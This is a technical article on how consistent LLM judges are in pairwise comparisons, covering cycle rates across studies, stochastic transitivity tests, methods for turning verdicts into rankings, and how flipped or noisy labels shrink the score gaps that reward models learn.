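GPT-4 Turbo also compared all 20 models in the study with each other. The win rates over all prompts contained no cycles. When the researchers instead used a single random order and one call per comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

The researchers then ranked the models 20 times, each time by win rate against a different opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models held the same position in two rankings. This measure is strict, because two close models that swap places both count as having moved.

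Xu and colleagues attribute the changes to intransitive verdicts and recommend tournaments instead of a fixed opponent. But a ranking can change with the opponent even when the verdicts on every prompt fit one order. Suppose a judge ranks the completions of models A, B, O and P as follows:

- On the first prompt, A is best, then O, B and P.
- On the second prompt, B is best, then P, A and O.

Against O, A wins on both prompts and B wins on one. Against P, B wins on both and A wins on one. Changing the opponent therefore reverses the ranking of A and B, even though neither prompt has a cycle. This happens because the models have different strengths on different prompts.

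The win rates also depart slightly from the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should then win 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

### Cycle rates for newer judges

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called the cycle incidence rate, which is the share of prompts whose verdicts contain at least one cycle. The paper uses four completions per prompt from RewardBench 2. A later version includes newer judges and reports rates from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If each verdict were decided by a coin flip, the expected rate would be 62.5%.

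A lower cycle rate can accompany lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge Qwen3-32B. The most accurate prompt picked the right completion in 85.7% of decided comparisons and had the highest cycle incidence, 6.7%. The least accurate, at 76.8%, had the lowest, 2.3%. The researchers explain that cautious prompts lead to more ties, and a tie cannot complete a cycle.

These figures also show that the errors can't be both independent and equally common on every pair. If the judge independently got each pair wrong 14.3% of the time, about 34% of sets of four would contain a cycle, five times the actual rate. Ties explain only a small part of the difference, since about 92% of comparisons had a winner. Many of the wrong verdicts must either follow a consistent bias or fall on close pairs, where they rarely cause cycles.

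In long-form question answering, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its test seems to have a different chance baseline. It first takes the verdicts on A against B and B against C, and calls the triple untestable if B wins both, because the third verdict then can't create a cycle. If the rates leave out every triple that can't form a cycle at that point, coin flips would give 50% instead of 25%. The reported rates would then correspond to roughly 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

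Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, cycles made up 0.8% to 4.1% of triples, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. For fluency, the share reached 67% with one judge. Gupta and Kumar argue that the low averages hide widespread inconsistency. However, much of the contrast arises because eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a rate of 0.8% would put a cycle in about a third of documents.

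They also say the cycles aren't random noise, because a few documents have a great many of them. But random errors can produce this pattern too. If a judge ranks eight summaries correctly but reverses the best and the worst, that single error creates six cycles, one for each summary ranked between them.

The next table puts the four studies on roughly the same scale. It gives a range for the cycle incidence rate because a set of four with a cycle normally has one or two cyclic triples among its four triples.

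| Study | Reported rate | Approximate share of triples with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, without ties | 0.2–2.9% of triples | 0.2–2.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar, coherence | 0.8–4.1% of triples | 0.8–4.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 5.0–8.2% of sets of four | 1.3–4.1% |
| Jahan and colleagues | 4.7–15.3% of testable triples | 1.6–5.7% |
| Coin flips | | 25% |

The tasks differ, so the table can't show which judge is best, but every rate is far below chance. Brocai and Becker probably found no cycles because they counted a changed choice as a tie, which removes most verdicts on close pairs. In their data, judges that changed their choice more often after a swap also had more intransitive ties (correlation 0.93). The two measures therefore largely overlap, as SAGE's two measures did.

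### One order with random errors

The simplest explanation for cycles is that the judge's verdicts follow one order, apart from occasional random errors. The evidence so far mostly fits this, provided that errors are more common on close pairs. Cycles are rare, and they mostly occur on prompts where the verdict also depends on position. With a strong judge, they are more common among similar models.

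According to *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), research on people has similarly found that they make intransitive choices mostly among options of nearly equal value. Gross violations of transitivity are rare once researchers allow for random variation in the answers.

Liu and colleagues build their method on this explanation. If errors are random, a verdict that appears in many cycles is more likely to be wrong, so they remove such verdicts before training. They acknowledge that a judge may weigh several qualities at once, in which case the method could remove valid preferences.

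A developer can test the explanation by checking which way the cycles run. With strengths λ, the Bradley–Terry probability of the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is

λA·λB·λC / [(λA + λB)(λB + λC)(λC + λA)]

Reversing all three verdicts gives the same expression for the probability, so under the Bradley–Terry model cycles in the two directions are equally likely, however far apart the completions are. If a developer repeats the three comparisons many times and the cycles nearly always run the same way, Bradley–Terry noise is not the cause. A cycle rate can't show this imbalance because it counts both directions together.

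### Several criteria or several orders

A judge can also produce a cycle without making any error, by following a reasonable rule with two criteria. Suppose three poems have these marks:

| Poem | Humour | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

The judge picks the funnier of two poems if their humour marks differ by more than 1, and otherwise the one with better rhymes. Every time it compares poems A, B and C, its verdicts form a cycle: it prefers A to B and B to C for their rhymes, but C to A because C is much funnier.

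Another possibility is that the verdicts mix several orders, each of which is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in elections in 1785. Suppose three readers rank the poems:

| Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Majority verdicts can form a cycle even when each reader is consistent. Suppose three readers rank three outputs from best to worst, with reader 1 choosing A, B, C, reader 2 choosing B, C, A, and reader 3 choosing C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A cycle in public votes on models could arise in the same way.

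A single language model could behave like the three readers if it picked one of their orders at random for each comparison. It would prefer A to B two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. One verdict on each pair would form a cycle 33% of the time, more often than with coin flips, and 8 out of 9 of these cycles would run in the majority's direction. If the model instead kept to one order for all the comparisons on a prompt, its verdicts would never form a cycle.

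Mixing orders can't explain every cycle. Any one order can agree with at most two of the three verdicts "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". However the orders are weighted, the probabilities must therefore satisfy

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

The three readers reach this limit exactly. The judge with the humour rule gives each of the three verdicts with certainty, so its total is 3, which no mixture of orders could produce.

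### Strong stochastic transitivity

When verdicts vary, researchers test whether the probabilities fit an order. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, defines three versions of the test. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. The versions differ in how often it must then prefer A to C:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires at least 50%.
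- **Moderate stochastic transitivity** requires more than 60%, the lower of the two figures.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity** requires at least 70%, the higher of the two.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts 78%, so it passes all three. Strong stochastic transitivity also holds for any other model that gives each item one score, adds random noise of the same kind to every score and picks the higher total. The gap between the scores of A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C, so the noise is no more likely to reverse it.

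A judge can fail the strong version and still have a clear order. The table shows how the tests come apart.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Majorities fit one order | Strong version holds | A mixture of orders could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 78% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Yes | No | No |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | No | Yes |
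| 80% | 80% | 20% | No | No | No |

In the second and third rows, the judge favours A over B, B over C and A over C, but it is less sure about A and C than equal noise would allow. This could happen if A and C are so different in style that they are hard to compare.

### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one order with equal noise could explain the choices of seven open models. The models chose the funnier joke, whom a runaway car should kill, the city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. The models saw every pair repeatedly, with four versions of the prompt and in both presentation orders, and had to choose one item.

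The test has four steps:

1. Rank the items by their average share of wins.
2. For every triple in that ranking, measure how far the top item's win rate against the bottom one falls short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires. Average these shortfalls, counting zero where there is none.
3. Fit a curve in which the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two items' average shares of wins and never falls as the gap grows. The curve can take any such shape, so the test does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula.
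4. Simulate 1,000 sets of choices from the curve and see how often their average shortfall is as large as the real one.

In nearly all cases, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the verdicts fit a single order with equal noise. This held even within a single prompt and presentation order, so differences in wording and position between comparisons don't explain it. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

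With this many comparisons, even small departures are statistically significant. The average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 1.1 to 5.8 percentage points for jokes and by 2.6 to 9.2 points for the moral dilemmas, depending on the model.

To explain the failures, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five orders. Each order has its own Bradley–Terry scores, and every choice comes from one of the orders or, sometimes, from a coin flip. For pairs left out of the fitting, the mixture usually predicted the choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

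A mixture of orders can't be the whole explanation. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained only one order, yet the choices still failed the test for a single order with equal noise. Unequal noise is one alternative, and the researchers say they can't distinguish a mixture from noise correlated across comparisons.

The extra orders also may not represent different values. OLMo 3 7B appeared to use nearly five orders for city populations, which have only one correct order. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orders and 41st in its main one. The extra orders in these cases look like recurring mistakes about particular cities.

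### Evidence against mixtures

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations separately. Five models, including GPT-5.2, judged which of two moral violations was worse. The violations represented seven principles, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each model saw six sets of vignettes in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. The researchers read the models' probabilities instead of sampling answers.

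| Pattern | Sets of choices that fit |
|---|---|
| Majorities fit one order | 60% |
| Every preference is at least 90% certain and fits one order | 13% |
| A mixture of orders could produce the probabilities | 22% |

Seven principles make 21 pairs, and coin flips would fit one order only 0.24% of the time, so 60% is far above chance. But the order was usually weak, and it depended on which violation came first. Swapping the two violations changed the ranking, created one or removed one in 26 of 30 cases.

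When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single order and a mixture. For three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Chawla and colleagues also combined data, fitting their mixtures to choices from all the prompts and both presentation orders together, so some of the orders in those mixtures may reflect wording or position rather than different standards.

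The test by Wasson and colleagues is strict, since a slight inconsistency in one pair can make a whole set fail. The models also answered without reasoning first, which may have made their choices less stable.

### From jokes and dilemmas to completions

None of these items were completions of the same prompt. Comparing jokes is the task closest to comparing poems, and it gives mixed support for several orders. The models' choices failed the test for a single order with equal noise, but a mixture of orders predicted new pairs little better than a single order did.

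The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over from jokes to completions. A judge of completions can check how well each one answers the prompt, and its instructions often list the criteria, whereas the joke judges were asked only which joke was funnier. But completions from one model are often very similar, which makes cycles more likely.

The warning about the Bradley–Terry model does carry over. A language model's choices can depart from it even when the prompt and presentation order stay the same, and collecting more verdicts won't fix this. The departure may also affect the size of the score gaps without changing the ranking. Ford and colleagues asked six models how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and what price change would make two offers equally attractive. No single set of dollar values fitted the answers, and they point out that preferences can follow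 a perfect order without having consistent sizes.

A developer can look for persistent cycles by repeating every comparison on a few prompts, in both presentation orders, and taking the majority verdict for each pair. Cycles from random errors should mostly disappear as the number of repeats grows, unless the completions are almost equally good. A Condorcet cycle appears more consistently with more repeats. With the three readers' orders, single verdicts reproduce the majority's cycle 30% of the time, while majorities of 51 verdicts reproduce it about 98% of the time.

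## Turning verdicts into a ranking

Suppose a judge compares four poems about goldfish, A, B, C and D, once per pair. A beats the other three, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. No order fits all six verdicts, so any ranking method has to handle the cycle somehow. Four common methods all put A first, but they treat B, C and D differently.

### Counting wins

The simplest method, known as Copeland's method, counts wins. A has three and the others have one each, so B, C and D tie for second place. Some versions count wins minus losses instead, which gives scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1.

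If the verdicts all fitted one order, the four scores would be 3, 1, −1 and −3. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) uses the distance between the actual scores and these values to help estimate how often its judge makes mistakes. Like a cycle count, this distance misses mistakes that produce a wrong but consistent order.

### Contradicting the fewest verdicts

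Kemeny's method ranks items by the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. The order A, B, C, D contradicts only "D beats B", A, C, D, B contradicts only "B beats C", and A, D, B, C contradicts only "C beats D". These three orders tie, and the method does not provide a way to break the tie.

The method makes sense if the poems have a true order and the judge gets each pair wrong independently with the same probability e, below one half. An order that contradicts k of the six verdicts then gives them a probability of

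e^k × (1 − e)^(6 − k)

so the order with the fewest contradictions is also the most likely. If e is 10% and all 24 orders were equally likely beforehand, A is the best poem with a probability of 89%. B, C and D are equally likely to be second.

Repeating the comparisons can break the tie. Suppose B beats C 90% of the time, C beats D 80% of the time, and D beats B only 55% of the time. Each majority that a ranking contradicts adds a penalty equal to its log-odds, which are 2.2, 1.4 and 0.2 respectively. Contradicting "D beats B" adds the smallest penalty, so the best order is A, B, C, D.

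With such weights, the best order may contradict more verdicts than another order does. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives an example with four items. One order contradicts a single verdict with log-odds of 25. Another contradicts two verdicts, with log-odds of 5 and 6, and is far more likely.

Finding the best order is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every long list. But in tests by Liu, Chen and Yan, an exact method took only 0.44 seconds for 18 items. The time slightly more than doubles with each extra item, so the method is practical for the completions of one prompt but not for a leaderboard of 129 chatbots.

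### Greedy ordering

A greedy method builds the order one item at a time and never revises it. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues use one to find the verdicts they remove before training:

1. Move any undefeated item to the front of the order, and repeat with the items that remain.
2. Move any item without a win to the back.
3. If every remaining item has both a win and a loss, give the next place at the front to the one with the most wins minus losses.
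4. When the order is complete, drop every verdict that contradicts it.

A goes first because it is undefeated. Among themselves, B, C and D have one win and one loss each, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If the program picks B, then C goes next because it beats D, which gives the order A, B, C, D and drops the verdict "D beats B". If the program picks C or D instead, it produces one of the other two Kemeny orders and drops a different verdict.

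The greedy method can also drop more verdicts than it needs to. Suppose W beats X and Y, X beats Y and Z, Y beats Z, and Z beats W. The order W, X, Y, Z contradicts only "Z beats W". But W and X both have two wins and one loss. If the program picks X first, it contradicts "W beats X" and must then drop a second verdict to break the cycle among W, Y and Z.

*Learning to Order Things* (Cohen, Schapire and Singer, 1999) builds a ranking greedily, by repeatedly picking the item with the most preference weight in its favour minus the weight against it. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) combines the verdicts of several language models, then uses a greedy ordering to remove cycles. For four or eight completions, a developer could find the best ordering exactly.

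### Bradley–Terry and the undefeated poem

The Bradley–Terry model gives B, C and D equal scores and treats the cycle as chance. It has no finite score for A, because A wins every comparison. If A's score is g above the others, A's three wins contribute 3·ln(1 + exp(−g)) to the loss, which keeps falling as g grows.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, state the general condition, which dates from 1957. A finite and unique fit exists only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. The split between A and the other three poems fails this test, but one loss by A in a repeated comparison would give every poem a finite score. The condition also rules out two groups that are never compared with each other, since the data can't then be used to estimate how far apart they are.

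The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large scores to the loss, such as λ times the sum of the squared scores. The best gap then satisfies

g × (1 + exp(g)) = 2/λ

| Penalty weight λ | Gap between A and the others | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 2.13 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 3.91 | 98% |

The verdicts are the same in every row, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the penalty, but the order doesn't change. A Bayesian prior that makes extreme scores unlikely works the same way.

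### When the rankings differ

The four methods make different assumptions about the cycle:

| Method | Result for B, C and D | Treatment of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Win counting | Level | The wins and losses cancel out |
| Kemeny | Three equally good orders | At least one verdict is a mistake |
| Greedy ordering | One of those orders, depending on an arbitrary choice | The program drops one verdict as a mistake |
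| Bradley–Terry with a penalty | Equal scores | The verdicts vary by chance |

The methods can also disagree when there is no cycle. Suppose a judge compares models A, B and C in pairs, using 100 prompts for each pair. A beats B by 55 to 45 and C by 55 to 45, while B beats C by 95 to 5. Copeland's and Kemeny's methods both rank the models A, B, C, because A wins both its match-ups and B beats C. But B has 140 wins and A has 110. When every pair meets equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks by total wins, so it puts B first.

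Which answer is better depends on the purpose. B is more likely to beat an opponent picked at random from the other two, but A wins more often than it loses against each of its opponents. A's lead is small enough to be due to chance, so a developer should probably collect more verdicts before choosing A on that basis.

The choice of ranking method often matters little when there is plenty of data. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, applied 72 ranking methods to the results of 20 models on four mathematics competitions, each with 30 questions that every model attempted 80 times. The average Kendall's τ between the other methods and a ranking by accuracy was 0.93 to 0.95. On each competition, between 19 and 34 methods gave exactly the same order. A few voting rules differed more, with τ as low as 0.68.

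With one attempt per question, the best methods reached only 0.78 to 0.86, so lack of data was a bigger problem than the choice among the better methods. But the questions had right answers, and one model "beat" another by solving a question the other got wrong. Such verdicts can't form a cycle on a single attempt, so the study can't show how well the methods handle a judge whose verdicts contain cycles.

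### Relaxing the Bradley–Terry model

Twenty models form 190 pairs, each with its own win probability, but the Bradley–Terry model describes all 190 probabilities with only 19 independent score gaps. Several recent methods loosen this restriction.

Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, keeps one score per item but learns the curve that turns a score gap into a win probability. The method alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the curve, which can take any shape that never falls as the gap grows. The curve can be flat around zero, so the method can predict an exact tie between items with different scores when there are too few data to separate them. It therefore ranks items by their total predicted win probability, not by their scores. It improved predictions for football, baseball and tennis, but Yamasaki didn't test it on language models.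 Because it gives each item only one score, it can't represent a cycle.

Liu, Chen and Yan study a model that gives each item two numbers, x and y, and sets the log-odds that A beats B to

xA·yB − yA·xB

If every y is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise it can represent cycles. For example, with B at (1, 0), C at (−0.5, 0.87) and D at (−0.5, −0.87), B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, each with probability 70%. The CloseSort algorithm quickly finds the most likely order under this model by treating each pair of numbers as an arrow and sorting the arrows by angle. However, the model can't fully represent the example that opens this section's comparison of methods, because when B, C and D form a cycle, no choice of numbers for A lets it beat all three.

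Another approach keeps the scores without assuming that the model is true. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines the scores as those whose differences are closest, in squared error, to the log-odds of all the pairs. These scores still have a clear meaning when the verdicts contain cycles, although they can't reproduce the cycles.

A developer can also filter the data before fitting the model. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, reword each prompt several times and discard the versions whose verdicts contain too many cycles. This should remove some noise. But cycles are more common when completions are close in quality, so the filter may favour prompts on which the models differ clearly and make the overall gaps between models look larger.

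### All pairs or one opponent

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu and colleagues tested whether comparing every pair of models gives a better ranking than comparing each model with one fixed opponent, as AlpacaEval does. GPT-4 Turbo judged all 190 pairings of 20 models (a round robin), and the researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. They compared both rankings with Arena's, which is based on human votes. The last column is derived from Kendall's τ.

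| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall's τ | Pairs in a different order from Arena, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One opponent | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| One opponent, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The round robin corrected five pairs without length control and four with it. Length control corrected far more, 17 or 18 pairs, with almost no extra computation. Comparing a model with more opponents doesn't remove a bias that affects every comparison.

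The fixed opponent was GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest of the 20 models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that strong opponents give poor rankings, so a mid-ranked opponent might have narrowed the gap. The gain must come from the additional match-ups rather than the Bradley–Terry formula, because counting total wins in a complete round robin gives the same order.

Using the judge's probabilities instead of rounding them to wins and losses brought the ranking slightly closer to Arena's. Without length control, 30 pairs were in a different order from Arena's with probabilities, compared with 32 with rounded verdicts.

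### Finding the right opponents

A round robin of 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts takes 152,950 comparisons, ten times as many as a single opponent, even before any order swaps. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper scheme called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM. It adds models to the leaderboard one at a time:

1. The new model plays a randomly chosen model on every prompt.
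2. The program fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the results so far.
3. The new model plays the model with the closest score that it hasn't yet met, and the program fits the scores again.
4. This continues until the new model has met about log₂ M opponents, where M is the number of models already on the leaderboard.

A model joining a leaderboard of 20 needs five opponents, and one joining a leaderboard of 100 needs seven. Building a leaderboard of 20 from scratch takes 65 pairings instead of the 190 in a full round robin. As with a mid-ranked fixed opponent, results near 50% give the most precise scores. In tests without length control, SWIM agreed with Arena almost as well as the full round robin did, and better than AlpacaEval, whatever the number of models.

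SWIM borrows from the Swiss system in chess, in which all the players start together. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, uses a Swiss tournament to rank 150 documents. It pairs them at random in the first round, then pairs documents that have similar numbers of wins and haven't been compared before. Each round takes at most 75 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 11,175.

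Two studies of language models suggest that such schedules lose little. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models as therapists, reports that four Swiss rounds gave nearly the same ranking as a round robin at about half the cost. *HumorRank* (2026) had two judges rank nine models by how funny they are. Kendall's τ between the judges' rankings was 0.889 with all 36 pairs per prompt, 0.861 with 12 pairs and 0.806 with eight. For nine models, the drop from 0.889 to 0.806 means that the judges disagree on the order of 3.5 pairs of models instead of 2. The first, eighth and ninth places stayed the same, so using fewer pairs mainly affected the middle of the ranking. However, agreement between the judges doesn't show that either ranking is right.

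Raw win counts can mislead after a Swiss tournament, because the players have faced opponents of different strength. Bradley–Terry scores account for this. One can also break ties by adding up the wins of each player's opponents, a total that chess players call the Buchholz score.

### Spending comparisons where they matter

Often a developer only needs to know which few models are best. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) discards weak models early and uses the rest of the budget to separate the top ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) concentrates on models near the cutoff. If the aim is to find the best five models, comparing the fifth with the sixth is far more useful than comparing the first with the twentieth.

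Changing the schedule of comparisons can't correct a judge's bias. The second of these papers shows that comparisons alone can't separate an item's quality from the judge's preference for how it's presented, because either could produce a high score. In its tests of 15 judges, cheap models strongly preferred wordy answers and frontier models didn't, so the developer has to test each judge.

Choosing each comparison based on earlier results also makes the verdicts depend on one another, so ordinary confidence intervals may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives intervals that remain valid. The method combines a limited number of human verdicts with many cheap predictions from a language-model judge. In simulations, it cut costs substantially without losing precision, even when the judge's quality varied.

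### Many prompts or one

Rankings of models are more reliable when they average over many prompts. Suppose a judge prefers model A's completion to model B's on 55% of prompts in the long run. A single prompt puts the models in the wrong order 45% of the time, and a majority over five prompts does so 41% of the time. With 500 prompts, the risk falls to about 1%.

Small numbers of prompts also produce more cycles. Liu, Chen and Yan took scores that ten judges had given to answers from 63 models, sorted the models into groups of seven with similar ability, and compared the models in each group on five questions at a time. In 35% of cases, the majority results contained a cycle. Because the verdicts came from separate scores, no single question could have a cycle, so every cycle arose from combining questions on which the models ranked differently, as in Condorcet's example of the three readers.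 By contrast, Xu and colleagues found no cycles between models after averaging over 805 prompts and both orders.

The choice of method matters more for such small samples. Liu, Chen and Yan measured how far each ranking fell short of the best weighted Kemeny order, as a share of the total log-odds. When the results contained a cycle, the average shortfall was 5.5% for CloseSort, 7.1% for Copeland's method and 8.8% for Bradley–Terry. When there was no cycle, Copeland's method did better than CloseSort. The measure favours methods with the same aim as Kemeny's and doesn't show which ranking people would prefer. With only seven models, a program can find the exact Kemeny order anyway.

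A ranking of completions of a single prompt can't average out the judge's errors across prompts. If the judge gets each pair wrong 10% of the time, the best of eight completions wins all seven of its comparisons only 48% of the time. Repeating the comparisons reduces random errors, but not position bias or a preference for longer text.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the tournament format matters in this setting. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan trips. For each request, the model wrote eight plans, a judge compared pairs of them in both orders, and each plan's rank determined its reward. The table shows how often the trained model's plans beat those of a set of stronger models, averaged over five kinds of request.

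| Format | Pairs compared, for eight plans | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| One fixed opponent | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

In the seeded format, all the plans first play one fixed opponent, and the results set the draw for a knockout tournament so that the strongest plans don't meet in the first round. This format used half as many comparisons as the round robin and gave nearly the same result. But the test had only 250 requests, so each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points. The experiment clearly shows that training on rankings helped, but it only suggests which format is best.

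Choosing one answer doesn't require ranking the rest. *BOSS* (2026) samples many solutions to a reasoning problem, groups them by their final answer and keeps the most common answers. It then uses its remaining budget to compare answers that could still win, repeating comparisons and randomizing the order. For the four goldfish poems, a method like this could stop once confidence in A was high enough, without resolving the cycle among the others.

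The cycle matters when every rank earns a different reward. ArenaRL spaces its rewards evenly, so four poems would get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If the program broke the tie between B, C and D arbitrarily, training would favour one of them over another without evidence that it was better. Using each poem's share of wins as its reward would avoid this, because A would get 1 and the others would each get 0.33.

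## Training reward models on inconsistent verdicts

A developer who trains a reward model usually has only one verdict per pair, so they can't average repeated verdicts on the same pair. Training still averages across pairs, because many pairs differ in similar ways. If judges prefer clean rhymes in most pairs of poems, a few verdicts for clumsy rhymes won't stop the reward model from learning that preference. How much inconsistency training can tolerate depends mainly on whether the mistakes are random.

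### Random flips

Suppose verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, and an accident then reverses each one with probability f. If A originally beats B with probability P, the chance that the record shows a win for A is

P′ = (1 − f)·P + f·(1 − P)

If the true reward gap between two outputs is 2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the better output wins 88% of comparisons. When 20% of verdicts are flipped at random, it wins 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 73%. This is the win rate Bradley–Terry predicts for a gap of 1, so the reward model learns a gap of about 1, even with more training verdicts.

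| True gap | Learned gap, 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |

The learned gap between two completions always has the right sign, and larger true gaps still give larger learned ones. But the learned gaps don't add up. Two gaps of 1 are each learned as 0.57, which sum to 1.14, while a gap of 2 is learned as 0.99. A reward model that gives each completion one score can therefore only approximate these gaps. Its scores still rank the completions correctly if every pair is compared equally often, because the ranking then follows total wins.

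Inconsistent verdicts mainly increase the amount of data needed. If a fraction f of verdicts is flipped, the number needed to tell which of two close completions is better grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f)². That is 2.8 times as many with 20% flipped and 25 times as many with 40%, and at 50% no amount of data is enough.

A developer who knows f can put the formula for P′ into the loss and recover the original gaps. In practice f is unknown and varies between pairs, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a neural network to estimate each pair's chance of a flip from its content.

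### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that shrunken reward gaps do no harm if a reward model only has to rank completions correctly. They assume that annotators are never worse than chance and are more often right when the true difference is larger. Under that assumption, the order that agrees best with the annotations is the true order, even if many individual annotations are wrong.

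They also prove a bound for reward models that fit the annotations imperfectly, but its conditions are hard to meet. In one setting, the reward model must agree with 99.75% of annotations, and annotators must be right at least 97% of the time on 95% of pairs. The bound then guarantees the correct order for only 70% of pairs. Human annotators often agree on only 60% to 80% of pairs, so the general argument is more useful than the bound.

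Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the reward, since developers weigh it against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Halving every score gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so a developer can correct for uniform shrinkage by lowering the penalty. This correction doesn't work if some prompts have noisier labels than others, because score gaps shrink more on the noisier prompts and training then gives those prompts less weight.

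### Experiments with damaged labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's conversation data and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points. It stayed above 61% with 30% flipped and fell to chance with 50% flipped.

The score gaps shrank much sooner. The average gap halved at 16% flipped labels for the smaller model and at 33% for the larger one. The formula for P′ predicts halving at 15% to 25% for true gaps of up to 3, so the larger model tolerated more flipped labels than predicted. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss this shrinkage.

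Afsharrad and colleagues replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50%, and 0.532 with 100%, which is close to chance. A random label is right about half the time, so randomizing 50% of labels does roughly as much damage as flipping 25%. Safety scores fell the least, while scores on reasoning and difficult chat fell more.

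Estimates of the noise in real data fall within the range where gaps shrink noticeably. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise in Anthropic's data at 39%. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to find labels that differed from its own, which made up 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of a summarization dataset. Reversing those labels improved DPO results on both datasets, which is good evidence that many of them were wrong, although such labels can also record unusual preferences.

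Wu also tested errors concentrated on particular pairs. When the verdicts were reversed on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models learned almost nothing, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did little damage. This is closer to a test of systematic bias than of noise, because Wu reversed every verdict in the chosen group. Judges do make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but a judge who can't tell two completions apart picks the worse one only about half the time.

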